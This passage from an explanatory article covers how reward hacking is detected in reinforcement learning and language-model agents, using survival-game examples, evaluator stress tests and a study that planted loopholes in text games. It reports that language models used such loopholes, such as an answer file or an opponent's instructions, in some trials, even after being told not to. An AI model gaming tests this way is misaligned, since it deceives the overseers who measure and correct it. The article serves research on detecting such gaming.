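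Alarms would be less reliable if hacking were rarer. If it occurred in 2% of episodes and the detectors made errors at the same rates, only about one alarm in five would be correct.

In a survival game where the true reward is 1 for every step alive, the proxy return divided by the true return is the average proxy reward per step. This ratio rises from 1 to 3 when the reckless policy replaces the careful one, so a detector that tracks it could detect the change. A detector that looks for a correlation between the two rewards within an episode would not work, because the correlation cannot be computed when the true reward is constant while the agent is alive.

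Shihab and colleagues also tested several remedies, including rebalanced rewards and limits on behaviour. Together these reduced hacking by 54.6% and lowered performance by 9.1%. In a separate experiment with 600 training runs, dense rewards led to less hacking than sparse ones, so a dense reward is not dangerous in itself. Aligning the reward closely with the true objective reduced hacking even more.

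*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* is the paper's January 2026 revision. An evaluator stress test changes something that should or shouldn't affect a score and checks how the score responds. For example, a designer could put the creature in the river with its water already full. If another drink still earns the full reward, the reward isn't measuring what keeps the creature alive.

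#### Planting loopholes on purpose

A detector is hard to judge without knowing which agents exploited a fault. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, solve this by planting loopholes in text games and automatically recording when a language model uses one. The loopholes include a file that contains the answer in Wordle, bugs in a game's code, and access to an opponent's instructions.

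Across 21 games, 12 models used a loophole in an average of 17.2% of trials, each a series of three games. The rate ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Further tests on five of the models found that they generally used loopholes more in harder games. Explicitly forbidding loophole use reduced the rate, but not to zero.

Roth and colleagues also report how often each model won without using a loophole. This measure may overstate the performance of models that cheat mainly in difficult games, because it leaves those games out.

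The study measures the models' behaviour but doesn't test detectors. A designer could run a detector on the same games and count its missed cases and false alarms. The designer could also plant a loophole in a survival game, such as a square beside the wolves that gives a reward at every step. The designer would then know exactly when an agent was exploiting the loophole and could check whether the detector flagged it.

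A detector that finds planted loopholes may still miss ones that nobody thought of. The method also needs a game without existing bugs, and it can't always show whether a model opened a file to cheat or just to explore.

### What must the designer already know?

Most of these methods depend on knowing at least part of the true objective:

| Method | What the designer must supply |
|---|---|
| Recording lifetime | Confirmation that a long life is the aim |
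| Control experiment | The intact reward or another trusted score |
| Penalty for death | The cost of a death relative to other rewards |
| Constraint | A measurable harm and an acceptable limit |
| Intrinsic fear | A way to recognise a catastrophe once it has happened |
| Uncertainty discounting | No true objective, but disagreement wherever the reward is wrong |
| Shihab and colleagues' detectors | A well-defined true objective |
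| Planted loopholes | The loopholes themselves |

An objective can be easy to measure even when it is hard to learn from. In Eden, the designer could train on a dense reward, then keep the saved policy that lived longest in fresh test episodes. With the altered reward, lifetimes fell so early that the policy kept might have had little training.
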